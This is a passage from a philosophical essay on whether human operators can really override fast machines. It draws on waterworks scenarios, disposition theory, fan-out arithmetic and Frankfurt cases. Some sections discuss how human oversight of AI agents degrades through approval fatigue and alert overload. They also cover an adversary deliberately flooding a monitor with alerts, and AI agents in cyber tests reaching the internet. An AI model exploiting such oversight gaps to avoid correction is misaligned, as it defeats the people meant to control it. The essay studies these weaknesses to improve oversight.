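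The way people measure a response can hide a delay like this one. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, such as water and power supplies, and lists decisions at machine speed among the failures that prevent people from intervening in time. One of its five proposed criteria for judging whether a system is safe to deploy is the time from detecting a problem to containing it. OpenAI began to stop the runs five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July and took its first containment measures within about a day of it. If the alert on 27 June counts as detection, containment took more than three weeks. Counting from 19 July also leaves out the eight days after the break-in began, when the harm took place. The time inequality includes those days because it counts from the start of the fault.

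### A power that nobody knew to use

The commands that OpenAI's staff used on 19 July would presumably have stopped the runs on 11 July. If having an ability just means that you would succeed if you tried, then OpenAI seems to have had the ability to stop the attack on 11 July.

But this standard can be too generous. Somebody who doesn't know a safe's combination is physically able to dial the right numbers, and the safe would open if he did. Its owner would still be right to think he can't open it. Anyone who believes that ability requires knowledge could say the same of OpenAI during the attack.

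The comparison is imperfect, because the man at the safe doesn't know *how* to open it, whereas OpenAI's staff knew how to stop a test run but didn't know they had a reason to. It seems more accurate to say that they were able to stop the runs, even during the attack, but weren't able to stop them *in response to* the attack. For that they would have had to notice it, and noticing is the first term in the inequality. The operator at the waterworks would be in a similar position if the gauge on the fast line were broken. Her button would work, but she would learn of the overdose only after people had become ill.

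This description of the case also shows that the fix was for OpenAI's staff to learn of the attack sooner. A quicker way to end the runs would have made little difference.

Ignorance is a weaker explanation for what happened on 27 June, when staff investigated the alert, traced the activity to one of the company's own tests and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. They had a working command and at least some reason to use it. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

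### Choosing when to switch it on

Someone who lights a firework can't stop it, but she chooses when and where to light it. Similarly, a slow operator might control a fast machine by deciding when to switch it on. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine to perform as intended. They quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that people can exercise judgement through automation. The delegation thought that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any.

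Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, makes a related argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. She begins with a hypothetical scenario set in the near future. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. It sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone strikes anyway, killing six noncombatants.

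Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether this operator had control. The developers set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner authorised it to strike in remote areas. Trabucco considers whether to use such a weapon in a particular environment the most critical decision at the planning stage.

The operator faced a deadline only because the drone was designed to fire unless she rejected the strike. She had used 12 seconds and the drone fired at 14, so she had two seconds left for a rejection to take effect. If the drone had held its fire until she approved, her delay would have protected the six people, though the vehicle might have escaped. Article 36, the British organisation that introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, called for a human operator to initiate each attack by a positive action. Trabucco replies that this would give up the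 speed that makes autonomous weapons useful. The time inequality applies only to machines that carry on unless somebody stops them, and designers often choose that default because they want the speed.

The planner had some control, since she could keep the drone away from cities, which would probably save lives. But the strike in the scenario seems to have fallen within the limits she set, and people died. She had to set those limits using what she knew beforehand. Knight likewise chose the day on which its new software would start taking orders, without knowing that one server still lacked it. OpenAI let its cyber tests resume on 7 July after making repairs, and agents reached the internet the next day. In both cases, people chose when to switch the machine on, but that choice didn't protect them from a problem they hadn't foreseen.

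Suppose the fast dosing line has 10 faults in 1,000 days, and 5 of them fall on the 50 days with thunderstorms. If the operator leaves the line off during storms, she loses 50 days' work but halves the number of overdoses, which is real control over the risk. But when one of the other five faults begins, the pump still stops at 20 seconds, five seconds after the water has left, unless somebody has built in limits beforehand.

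Deciding when to switch a machine on is therefore different from overriding it, which means acting on what it is already doing. Even the US policy on autonomous weapons doesn't rely on indirect control alone. Firlej and Taeihagh note that under the 2012 directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack as its operator intended should end the attack or request further human input.

The claim that a slow operator can override a fast machine is stronger when there is a warning. Knight's e-mails began 89 minutes before the market opened, which was probably long enough to keep the faulty system from trading at all. On the fast dosing line, a sensor that warned of a fault ten seconds before it began would give the operator 25 seconds instead of 15, and she needs 20. But the 20-second figure is for an operator watching one line. Trabucco doubts that a supervisor can keep pace with a fast machine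 in real time, and thinks it even less likely if she is monitoring several.

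## Can an operator who is too busy to try still override?

The operator at the waterworks now watches ten dosing lines from one desk. Each line has a working stop button, and most faults leave her several minutes to press it. One night, bad chemical from a shared supply disrupts several lines at once. She silences alarms, stops line 2 and answers a call from the supplier, and for ten minutes she doesn't look at the reading for line 7, which is overdosing. If she had tried to stop line 7, it would have stopped.

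Unlike the line with the small tank, line 7 isn't too fast for her. Only the first term of the time inequality is a problem, because she hasn't noticed. She hasn't tried to stop the line because she is overloaded, meaning that she has more demands on her attention than she can meet. Yet on the conditional analysis, she is able to do whatever she would do if she tried, so she was able to stop line 7 all along.

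### The red candy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example of this kind of problem that Keith Lehrer published in 1968. Somebody offers him a bowl of candy containing small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he is "utterly unable to touch one". The conditional that he would have taken one if he had chosen to could still be true, even though he lacks the ability to take one.

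Betty, the coma patient, raises the same problem. Whittle says of a man in a coma that an ability to walk *if he chooses to* seems hollow unless he can also choose. She considers this objection devastating to the version of the analysis that G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer used to defend free will.

Unlike the man in the coma, the overloaded operator is awake and trying to do several things. She can't try to stop line 7 because her attention is elsewhere and she would first have to think of it, so the line keeps running until someone alerts her. Her inability is easier to remove than Lehrer's. If a colleague shouted "Line seven!", she would probably press the button within seconds, whereas pointing at the candy wouldn't help Lehrer.

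Psychological research supports this picture. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite findings that working memory holds only about four items when people can't rehearse them, and that exceeding this limit makes thinking collapse rather than just slow down. High load also narrows attention, so a person may never perceive a genuine alert at the edge of her view, and nothing in her behaviour shows that she has missed it.

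Overload can make an attempt fail as well as prevent one. The operator might reach for the stop button for line 7 and hit the one for line 1. The conditional analysis then correctly implies that she was unable to stop line 7 at that moment. The analysis gives the wrong result when overload keeps her from trying at all.

"Too busy" often means only that someone has something more important to do. If the operator has seen the reading for line 7 but stops line 2 first because it supplies a hospital, she could have tried to stop line 7 and chose not to. Only an operator who never thinks about line 7 is in a position like that of the person in Lehrer's example. An accident investigator would have to ask her which it was, because the log would show no press on line 7 either way.

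### Attempts to repair the analysis

Donald Davidson tried to avoid the problem by removing the choice from the conditional. On his version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a person can do something intentionally if he would do it given desires and beliefs that made it reasonable. But Lehrer's aversion prevents him from wanting to eat a red candy, so the repaired conditional is still true of him. Similarly, the operator would stop line 7 if she believed it was overdosing, but overload keeps her from forming that belief.

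Christopher Peacocke kept the conditional and added a second requirement. The possibility that the person tries must be *close*, which roughly means that we can't reasonably rely on its not happening. In one version of his example, somebody releases toxic fumes near a train. The possibility that fumes get into a carriage is distant if the carriage has proper insulation, but close if some luggage merely happens to be blocking them. Lehrer's aversion is permanent, so we can rely on his not trying to take the candy, and Peacocke's account correctly implies that he is unable to take it.

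The encyclopedia gives a counterexample to Peacocke's account in which a person's aversion to red candy is a mood that comes and goes unpredictably. While the mood lasts, she can't eat a red candy. But it could lift at any moment, so the possibility of her trying is close, and the account wrongly counts her as able to eat one.

Overload is often like this mood. Alarms tend to come in bursts, and a five-second lull might be long enough for the operator to glance at line 7. If a lull could come at any time, she meets both of Peacocke's requirements even while she can't think about line 7 at all. If the alarms were certain to continue for ten minutes, we could rely on her not trying, and his account would give the right answer.

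Even with a better definition of closeness, Peacocke's requirement would be too weak for a safety review. He requires only that we can't count on the operator *not* trying, but the people running a waterworks need to be able to count on her trying. Her manager should be worried if she has only a one in five chance of reaching line 7, even though that would meet Peacocke's requirement.

One could also separate psychological from non-psychological ability and use the conditional only for the latter, a strategy the encyclopedia mentions and Rogers Albritton's work suggests. The operator would then have the non-psychological ability to stop line 7. This is accurate, but it describes little more than her arm, the button and the wiring, and an override also needs somebody to use it.

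### Can the obstacle be inside the operator?

The breaker and the faulty controller were outside the operator, but overload is a state of the operator herself. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside a thing can fink or mask that thing's dispositions. If it can, an overloaded operator keeps her disposition to respond to alarms, and the overload only masks it. Otherwise, she loses the disposition until the overload passes.

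Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that such an operator can't override, at least when the obstacle is lasting. They change Lewis's story so that the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance instead of standing guard over it. The enchantment gives the glass itself a property that would destroy its fragile structure if anyone struck it. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile.

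Their more ordinary example seems stronger. Joon is lactose intolerant because his body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk. When he mixes lactase into a milky drink, he feels fine, but he is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme masks it. Jim's body makes its own lactase, which does the same job. But nobody would say that Jim is also lactose intolerant and that his own lactase masks it.

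Sungho Choi argues for the same conclusion by pointing out what else we would have to accept if internal masks were possible. Simon Kittle reports two of his examples in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015). We would have to call aluminium disposed to rust, because it has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, even though it quickly grows a protective skin of oxide. We would also have to say that healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky, and that their ability to fly masks this.

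Randolph Clarke argues that finks and masks can be internal. In one of his examples, which Kittle also reports, a strong man acquires an internal property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke thinks the man is strong until he touches it. In another example, from Clarke's childhood, he broke free of the defenders in a game of American football, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He says he had been able to score, but he was also disposed to drop the ball while running, and that disposition masked his ability.

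Lauren Ashwell, who sides with Clarke, gives the example of a poisonous berry whose skin people can't digest. Anyone who swallows it whole comes to no harm. She argues that peeling the berry wouldn't make it poisonous, because the poison was there all along and the skin was masking it. Her opponents could answer that the flesh is poisonous but the whole berry is not. Handfield and Bird make the same distinction between a uranium pile alone and the pile with its fail-safe mechanism.

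How long the obstacle lasts seems to explain some of the disagreement. Jim's lactase and the aluminium's oxide are permanent, while Clarke dropped the ball on one afternoon. Handfield and Bird discuss a supporting suggestion from Michael Fara. Someone who gets a stomach ache from lemons might drink milk first and feel fine. Fara thinks he is still disposed to get the stomach ache, because the milk protects him only briefly, whereas an operation on his gut would remove the disposition. Handfield and Bird aren't sure they agree, but they accept the suggestion for the sake of argument and allow that a man called Saul may still be disposed to add correctly while he is too drunk to do it. They don't extend this to sums with twenty-digit numbers that he could never hold in his head.

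The overloaded operator resembles Saul in both respects. Her burst of alarms will end, as his drunkenness will, so on Fara's view she is still disposed to respond to an alarm on line 7. A quieter control room would unmask that disposition. But the limit on how much she can keep in mind is permanent. She was never disposed to follow ten failing lines at once, even in a quiet control room, just as Saul was never disposed to add twenty-digit numbers in his head.

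Overload is also probably not entirely internal. Handfield and Bird imagine someone who makes a mistake in a sum because a loud noise distracts him. They count the noise as an *external* obstacle, even though it works by affecting his concentration. The alarms and the telephone are likewise external to the operator, so even a philosopher who rejects internal masks could say that the alarms mask her disposition. A night without sleep would be a clearer example of an internal obstacle.

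If the reviewer is assessing the whole control room, the alarms are part of what he is assessing. On Handfield and Bird's view, a control room that always floods its operator with alarms during a shared fault has no disposition to stop line 7 in such a fault. The operator considered alone might still have that disposition, so retraining her would be the wrong fix.

Kittle thinks that Clarke and Choi could both be right about their examples. He argues that a description such as "disposed to fall" is incomplete until we add the circumstances. It isn't absurd to say that a healthy bird is disposed to fall in a vacuum. Dispositions also differ in how reliably they have to show themselves. Suppose a boy counts as disposed to run the ball all the way if he would do so in 30 per cent of cases, and as disposed to drop it if he would do so in 20 per cent. He can then have both dispositions. Ascribing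 two opposed dispositions becomes absurd when they share the same circumstances and each has to show itself nearly every time.

On Kittle's proposal, a control-room operator who catches 70 of every 100 failing lines during shared faults (the figures here are invented) might be disposed to catch them and also disposed to miss some. If she catches only 5, she has no reliable disposition to catch failing lines in those faults, however good she is on a quiet day. This agrees with Whittle's view that someone can have a global ability and lack the local one. The dispute over internal masks therefore affects how we describe an overloaded operator more than whether we should rely on her.

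### Any line, but not every line

An operator can be too busy even if she notices everything. Suppose all ten lines fail together, each takes her a minute to stop, and the water leaves all ten tanks after two minutes. She can save any two lines, so someone could truthfully write in a separate safety report for each line that she is able to stop it, even though she can't stop all ten.

Write "◇A" for "she is able to bring it about that A". Then:

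◇A and ◇B do not together entail ◇(A and B)

It is possible for her to save lines 1 and 2, or lines 7 and 8, but not all ten, because a minute she spends on one line is not available for the others. If she tried to stop all ten lines in time, she would fail, so the conditional analysis correctly implies that she is unable to do it.

Anthony Kenny, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, pointed out that he could pick a card on request that was either red or black, but couldn't pick a red card on request, or a black one. An operator could be in a similar position if her screen showed only the latest alarm and she could stop only the line it referred to. She could stop some line, but not any line she chose, so she might be unable to stop line 7 when it mattered most.

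Robotics has a simple formula for how many machines one person can look after. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called this number *fan-out*. Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person has to spend on it before she can leave it again:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each dosing line can run for 9 minutes unattended and then needs 1 minute of work, the operator can serve ten lines:

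9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10

While one line runs by itself for 9 minutes, she has time for nine others, and the line she started with makes ten. Now suppose that a shared fault makes every line drift out of range after 1 minute:

1 ÷ 1 + 1 = 2

The operator can keep two lines in order, which leaves eight unattended. She is as skilled as before, and every button still works. But the emergency makes her lose the ability to look after ten lines, because the fault that makes them all need attention also leaves her too little time to reach them all.

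The fall from ten to two may be an underestimate, because a faulty line is likely to need more work than a healthy one. If the interaction time rose to 3 minutes, the fan-out would be 1 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 1.3, so she could manage only one line.

A manager who gave her ten lines because the formula allowed ten would also have left her no spare time. A line that needs 1 minute in every 10 takes up a tenth of her attention, so ten healthy lines take up all of it. A line that needs 1 minute in every 2 takes up half. If just one of the ten lines develops the fault, the demand on her is:

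9 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.4

A fault on a single line therefore raises the total to 40 per cent more attention than she has. With six lines instead of ten, the same fault would bring the total to exactly 1. If all ten lines failed, the works would need five operators.

### Four ways to fail

Fan-out measures an operator's time, but someone with plenty of time can still fail to attempt an override. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that a person must meet to reduce the risks of a system she oversees. The examples in the last column apply these conditions to the waterworks.

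| Condition | What the operator needs | How the attempt can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The fuse has blown, or the software offers the stop command so briefly that she can't press it |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help | She doesn't know that line 7 is overdosing |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through | After a double shift, she sees the reading but can't concentrate long enough to act on it |
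| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risks, with due weight for other people's interests | She sees the overdose but lets it run because every stop means writing a report |

The condition of self-control answers Lehrer's objection. Lehrer would take the candy if he decided to, so he meets the requirement to follow a decision through, which is close to the old conditional analysis. He fails the requirement that he *can decide* to take it. The condition wouldn't work as a philosophical definition of ability, since it uses the word "can", but it is a better check on whether an operator can do her job than asking only what would happen if she pressed the button.

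Sterz and colleagues count some very fast reactions as self-controlled, such as when a person sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. So overload need not rule out every attempt to override. An operator who can't weigh ten readings might still hit a button when she hears a scream.

They also list things that tend to interfere with each condition. Exhaustion can weaken knowledge, self-control and intentions, and time pressure can weaken knowledge and causal power. An emergency at the end of a long shift could therefore weaken all four, even if the machine works perfectly. The list gives examples rather than measurements, so a manager can't use it to work out how long a shift is too long.

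Too little work can keep an operator from trying to override, just as too much can. Their example is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person can't keep her mind on it. By the fan-out formula she has time to spare, but she doesn't try to intervene because her mind has wandered.

An operator with bad intentions fails in a different way. If she lets line 7 run to avoid the paperwork, she is able to try to stop it but doesn't want to. She might also have been too overloaded to stop it even if she had wanted to. She would then resemble Harry Frankfurt's willing addict, who couldn't refuse his drug but has no wish to.

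### Supervising AI agents

People who supervise AI agents have a problem similar to that of the operator with ten lines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user is usually trying to get her own work done while she is also supposed to check the agent's plans, judge whether each step is safe and foresee the consequences. The agent produces plans and steps faster than she can properly review them.

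Many agents ask the user for approval before they take certain steps. In principle this protects an overloaded person, because the agent waits if she does nothing, whereas line 7 keeps running. But she wants the work finished, and approving a request is the quickest way to get rid of it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Such a user has acted, but she hasn't tried to decide whether the agent should go ahead, and a reader can't tell that from a log full of approvals.

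The fan-out formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose an agent works for 4 minutes and then makes a request that takes 1 minute to read properly. The user can keep five agents busy, since 4 ÷ 1 + 1 = 5. If she runs twenty agents and doesn't want any of them to wait, she has to cut the time she spends on each request:

4 minutes ÷ (20 − 1) ≈ 13 seconds

The formula would now give her a fan-out of twenty, but she would supervise all twenty agents badly. A high fan-out shows only that she can keep many agents running.

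The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite fits this account but doesn't establish how common the problem is. Their position paper contains no measurements of its own and draws on users' own reports, decades of research into automation, and some early studies of people using AI. In one of these studies, experienced developers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Shortcuts like these can be a sensible use of limited time. A study would have to compare how many harmful steps reviewers let through at low and high workloads to show that the shortcuts defeat oversight.

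The paper also argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" over time. It draws partly on Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. This would be a different loss from overload. An operator who is out of practice may notice the fault and try to correct it, but fail because she no longer knows how, so the old conditional is false for her. A test in which somebody told her to take over would reveal this problem, but it might not reveal overload, because the instruction would direct her attention to the right machine.

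There are figures for people who deal with automated alerts, though they are older and don't come from the supervision of agents. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by Vectra AI, a company that sells security software. Teams that guard computer networks received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, which is one every 19 seconds around the clock. They couldn't deal with 67 per cent of them, and they said that 83 per cent were false alarms. If the alerts they left were a random selection, the number of genuine ones among them would be:

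4,484 × 0.17 × 0.67 ≈ 511 a day

Analysts learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless, so the selection surely isn't random and the real number is probably lower. The figures also come from a vendor with an interest in showing that security teams need help. But hospitals have a similar problem. Conklin and colleagues cite studies in which 85 to 99.4 per cent of clinical alarms were invalid, and nurses in intensive care faced as many as 350 alarms per bed per day.

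People in these jobs may come to ignore alarms even when they have time to check them. Conklin and colleagues call this rational when nearly all past alarms were false, but catastrophic when an alarm is real. An operator like this can try to override, but she no longer believes she has a reason to. A second operator would relieve an overloaded colleague, but might soon learn to ignore the same alarms.

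Conklin and colleagues focus mainly on submarines. In their scenario, a technician helps track nearby vessels and plan the use of weapons while watching a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI system flags unusual activity and gives its reasoning, which the technician is supposed to review. His workload is highest when the submarine is near the surface, surrounded by other vessels and manoeuvring often. The researchers argue that an intrusion would also do the most damage in these conditions, because the crew couldn't simply surface and hand the problem to experts on shore.

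If they are right, the technician is least likely to try when trying matters most. The submarine's situation both makes him busy and makes an intrusion worse. But the intrusion itself doesn't cause his overload, unlike the shared fault at the waterworks. The paper acknowledges that the two effects don't always occur together. Evading a torpedo with no outside connections means a heavy workload and little exposure to intruders, while a routine period of communication means a light workload and more exposure.

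Conklin and colleagues' central claim is that a submarine's operating conditions predict how well its crew reviews alerts, which they present as a hypothesis for others to test. They also warn that an adversary may be able to influence the number of alerts. An intruder could then overload the technician on purpose, without touching the controls that would stop the attack.

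## Is an operator responsible for not using an override that would have failed?

The operator at a waterworks sees that line 7 is overdosing. She isn't overloaded and she knows what the reading means, but every stop requires a report, so she lets the line run, and people who drink the water become ill. An engineer later finds that a power surge had blown the fuse in the stop circuit before the operator saw the reading. She had believed that the stop button worked, but pressing it would have done nothing. She tells the investigators that she couldn't have stopped the line anyway.

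People often defend themselves by saying they had no alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives "I had no choice" and "It was unavoidable" as examples, and suggests that such defences appeal to the principle of alternative possibilities. According to this principle, people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently.

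### Jones and Black

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Frankfurt argued that this principle is false. In his example, Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat frightens Jones so badly that he forgets his decision and acts out of fear, he isn't responsible for the action. If the threat would have been enough to make him act, but he acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thought he is as responsible as he would have been without the threat. A coerced person has an excuse because the threat makes him act, not merely because he has no alternative.

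A critic could reply that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore changed the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather keep this hidden, so he watches while Jones makes up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will hypnotise him or manipulate his brain to make him decide to do it and then do it. Black might be able to tell in advance because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. In fact, Jones decides on the action by himself, and Black does nothing.

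Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but Frankfurt thought it would be unreasonable to excuse him for that reason, because his inability "played no role at all in leading him to act as he did". Philosophers call Black a counterfactual intervener because he does nothing but would have blocked Jones if Jones had been about to act differently.

### The dead button

The blown fuse didn't influence the operator's decision, just as Black didn't influence Jones's. She would have let the line run even if the fuse had been sound. By Frankfurt's reasoning, the engineer's discovery doesn't excuse her for ignoring the reading.

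The case would be different if she had known about the fuse. Suppose she had seen from the lamp on the control desk that the stop circuit was dead, and so had not pressed the button. Her inability would then explain why she didn't press it, and nobody could reasonably blame her for not pressing, though she might still have had a duty to run to the hand valve.

Black would have controlled Jones's *decision*, but nothing would have changed the operator's mind or held back her hand. She could have pressed the button, though pressing it wouldn't have stopped the line. So even somebody who accepts the principle of alternative possibilities can blame her for not trying.

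It is harder to say whether she is also responsible for the overdose. Frankfurt's example doesn't settle this, because Jones performs the action himself, while the operator only failed to prevent something that a faulty controller was doing. We don't usually hold people responsible for failing to prevent a harm that they couldn't have prevented. She was content to let the harm happen, but that seems to be a reason to think badly of her rather than to attribute the illnesses to her.

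The difference also protects the operator's case from a well-known objection to Frankfurt, which Yishai Cohen describes as a dilemma in *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*. If the past and the laws of nature determine everything Jones does, then assuming he is responsible begs the question, since that is part of what philosophers dispute. If they don't, then Black can't infallibly predict from any earlier sign what Jones will decide, and Jones might decide otherwise before Black can stop him. The operator's case doesn't depend on prediction, because the fuse would make a press fail however the operator came to make it.

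### Was the ability only masked?

Michael Fara and Michael Smith both defend the principle by arguing that Jones had an alternative. Whittle quotes Fara's argument that Black is a "potential masker" of Jones's ability to act otherwise, one who would block its exercise without removing it. Jones is still disposed to act otherwise when he tries, even though Black would keep the disposition from showing. On this view, Jones is responsible and could have done otherwise, as the principle requires.

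In *Rational Capacities*, Smith starts from the ordinary contrast between someone who has a rational capacity but fails to exercise it, and is responsible for the failure, and someone who lacks the capacity and is not. *Finking Frankfurt* (Cohen and Handfield 2007) explains how this applies to a case based on *Hamlet*. Laertes stabs Hamlet of his own accord, while Claudius waits to activate a device in Laertes' brain if Laertes wavers. For Smith, Laertes is responsible only if he can form correct beliefs about what he ought to do and can bring his actions into line with them. Smith says that to find out whether Laertes has these capacities, we should "abstract away" from things outside the relevant parts of his brain that aren't interfering with him, including Claudius and his device. Laertes can therefore keep these capacities while Claudius merely waits, just as the glass in Lewis's example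 stays fragile while the sorcerer waits for someone to strike it.

On Fara's analysis, a fuse that blew recently only masks the operator's ability to stop the line, so she kept the ability and failed to use it. This would make her as responsible for the overdose as an operator with a working button, which seems too harsh.

Smith's version seems to fit the operator better. She could see what she ought to do and could have acted on it, and the fuse affected neither capacity. This explains why she is to blame for not trying, without implying that the line could have stopped. The explanation works only because Smith's capacities concern her judgement and self-control, which belong to her part of the override.

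### Obstacles inside the agent

Cohen and Handfield accept Smith's account of Laertes, but they argue that it fails for another of Frankfurt's characters, the willing addict. Her craving would force her to take the drug if she went without it for long enough. She never goes without it that long, because she chooses to take it regularly, and she may not realise she is addicted. She seems responsible for taking it, although she couldn't have refrained.

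In the addict's case, the blocker is part of the agent. Cohen and Handfield use Sungho Choi's test for whether a thing has a disposition, which asks whether any exact duplicate of the thing, under the same laws of nature, obviously has that disposition. A duplicate of Laertes with no Claudius nearby could plainly refrain from stabbing Hamlet, but a duplicate of the addict would also be addicted. So the addiction removes her ability to refrain rather than masking it. If she is responsible anyway, then responsibility doesn't require that ability.

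Smith could answer that the willing addict's addiction isn't part of her real self. Cohen and Handfield reply that he would then have to say the same of the unwilling addict, who hates his addiction and struggles against it in vain. So Smith would have to credit this man with the ability to resist, even though he seems blameless because he can't. Smith could also deny that the willing addict is responsible, but Cohen and Handfield think she and Laertes are either both responsible or both not responsible.

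The argument depends on the claim that nothing inside a thing can mask or fink its dispositions, which philosophers such as Randolph Clarke reject. The argument also doesn't apply to the operator with the dead button, since the fuse isn't part of her.

It might apply to her colleague on the next shift. After years of false alarms, he has a habit of silencing every alarm within a second, and he would do it even if he meant to check the reading. Tonight, he silences the alarm on line 7 on purpose because he wants to finish his crossword. It seems right to blame him, and the habit doesn't excuse him because he didn't act from it. On another night, he might want to check the reading and find that he had already silenced the alarm. He would then be more like the unwilling addict, and the investigators would do better to ask who let the false alarms go on for years.

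### Ben's ropes and Jones's device

Whittle objects that Fara and Smith have the wrong ability in mind. In Whittle's example, Ben, an excellent swimmer, has been tied to a chair and watches a child drown in a lake. Ben has the global ability to swim, but this is irrelevant to whether he is responsible for not saving the child. His responsibility depends on whether he can swim while tied to the chair. Whittle argues by the same reasoning that Frankfurt was right to ask what Jones could do with the device present.

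Yishai Cohen makes a similar point with a hypothetical case about the swimmer Michael Phelps. Phelps is walking in a dry part of the Grand Canyon when an armed fan threatens to kill a bystander unless Phelps immediately swims 200 metres butterfly. Phelps has the skill but no water, so nobody could hold him responsible for not swimming.

A defender of Smith might say that Ben's ropes are holding him back, while Black's device is doing nothing. Smith calls Black a "standby cause", which has no effects of its own in the circumstances. Whittle answers that inactive things can still affect what somebody is able to do. A person can do less if her pacemaker is inactive, and she can walk home safely if a mugger stays inactive. So the device's inactivity alone doesn't justify ignoring it when we ask what Jones was able to do.

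The blown fuse is closer to the ropes than to Black, because it is already in place before anyone tries anything. But Ben knows that he can't move. He would be more like the operator if he woke from a nap without noticing the ropes, saw the child and stayed where he was because he didn't want to get wet. He would surely be to blame for that decision, but he could not have saved the child, and an inquiry into the drowning would have to record both facts.

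Whittle also considers whether responsibility might require at least the global ability. In her case of Globalised Jones, Black leaves the device in place permanently and programs it with every decision he wants Jones to make. By a series of coincidences, Jones always makes those decisions himself. Fara accepts that a permanent obstacle can remove an ability, as the nails do in his example of the restaurant barrel, so by Fara's standards Jones no longer has even the global ability to do otherwise. Jones still seems responsible for what he does.

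Whittle admits that this case is far-fetched and adds another. Guards in a concentration camp have conditioned Olive so that she can't disobey orders, except for the rare ones from Derek, which she knows she is free to refuse. Derek tells her to smash some windows, and she does. In most situations she can't do otherwise, but that doesn't excuse her, because she could have refused this order.

A stop button could be permanently dead without any such coincidences. If an electrician miswired it at installation and no operator has ever tried it during a fault, then no operator has ever been able to stop the line during a fault. An operator who ignored an overdose during those years would still be to blame for ignoring it. The counterpart to Olive's case is a button that fails in most faults but would work in tonight's. An operator who doesn't bother to press it can't excuse herself by citing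 its poor record.

### Helpers on standby

Levy, in *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, questions why we should ignore Black. He argues that the presence of "Frankfurt enablers", interveners who stand ready to help an agent do something, sometimes affects what the agent is capable of. If it does, he sees no principled reason to count enablers while ignoring interveners who would block the agent. Cova and Naar's *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?* summarises this as a charge of inconsistency, because we accept that an intervener's mere presence can give us capacities but not that it can take them away. Levy traces the inconsistency to a mistaken view that the mind depends only on what is inside a person.

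Yishai Cohen's main example has the same structure. Julie is standing on a cliff, and an injured camper needs help on the opposite cliff, much too far away to jump to. Black is hundreds of miles away, but he has put a device in Julie's brain that detects when she is about to decide to step off towards the camper. If it detects this, he will press a button that makes a bridge appear. Julie knows all this, but she walks away because she doesn't want to miss a concert. She could have helped the camper, but only because Black would have made the bridge appear. Now suppose that the bridge is already there and Black would remove it if the device detected the same thing. If Black's plans affect what Julie can do in the first case, they also do so in the second, and she can't help the camper.

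Levy thinks that Jones may have lost the capacities that responsibility depends on, and that Frankfurt therefore wasn't entitled to call him responsible. Yishai Cohen holds only that Jones lacked the ability to do otherwise, which leaves open that he is still responsible. *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual* (Cova 2014) defends Frankfurt's examples against Levy. Levy's conclusion seems hard to accept, since it could mean that a man who killed for his own reasons is excused because a stranger he never noticed was watching him.

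The demand for consistency is more persuasive, and it applies directly to overrides. A technician on call to close the valve by hand, a breaker that would cut the circuit, and software that would detect and block the operator's attempt all do nothing until she presses the button. A safety reviewer who counts the technician but ignores the breaker and the software will overestimate what the operator can do.

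A blocker can stop an operator whether or not she knows about it, but a helper may be no use to her unless she does. Yishai Cohen concedes that Julie would lack the ability to help if she didn't know about the bridge. Similarly, an operator who thinks her button doesn't work may never press it, in which case the technician won't come.

### Responsibility from earlier choices

When an operator has a good excuse, somebody else may still be responsible for the obstacle. Whittle mentions Alfred Mele's example of a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian. The driver couldn't have done otherwise at the moment of the collision, but he is responsible because he got drunk. Mele calls the driver's responsibility "inherited" rather than "direct".

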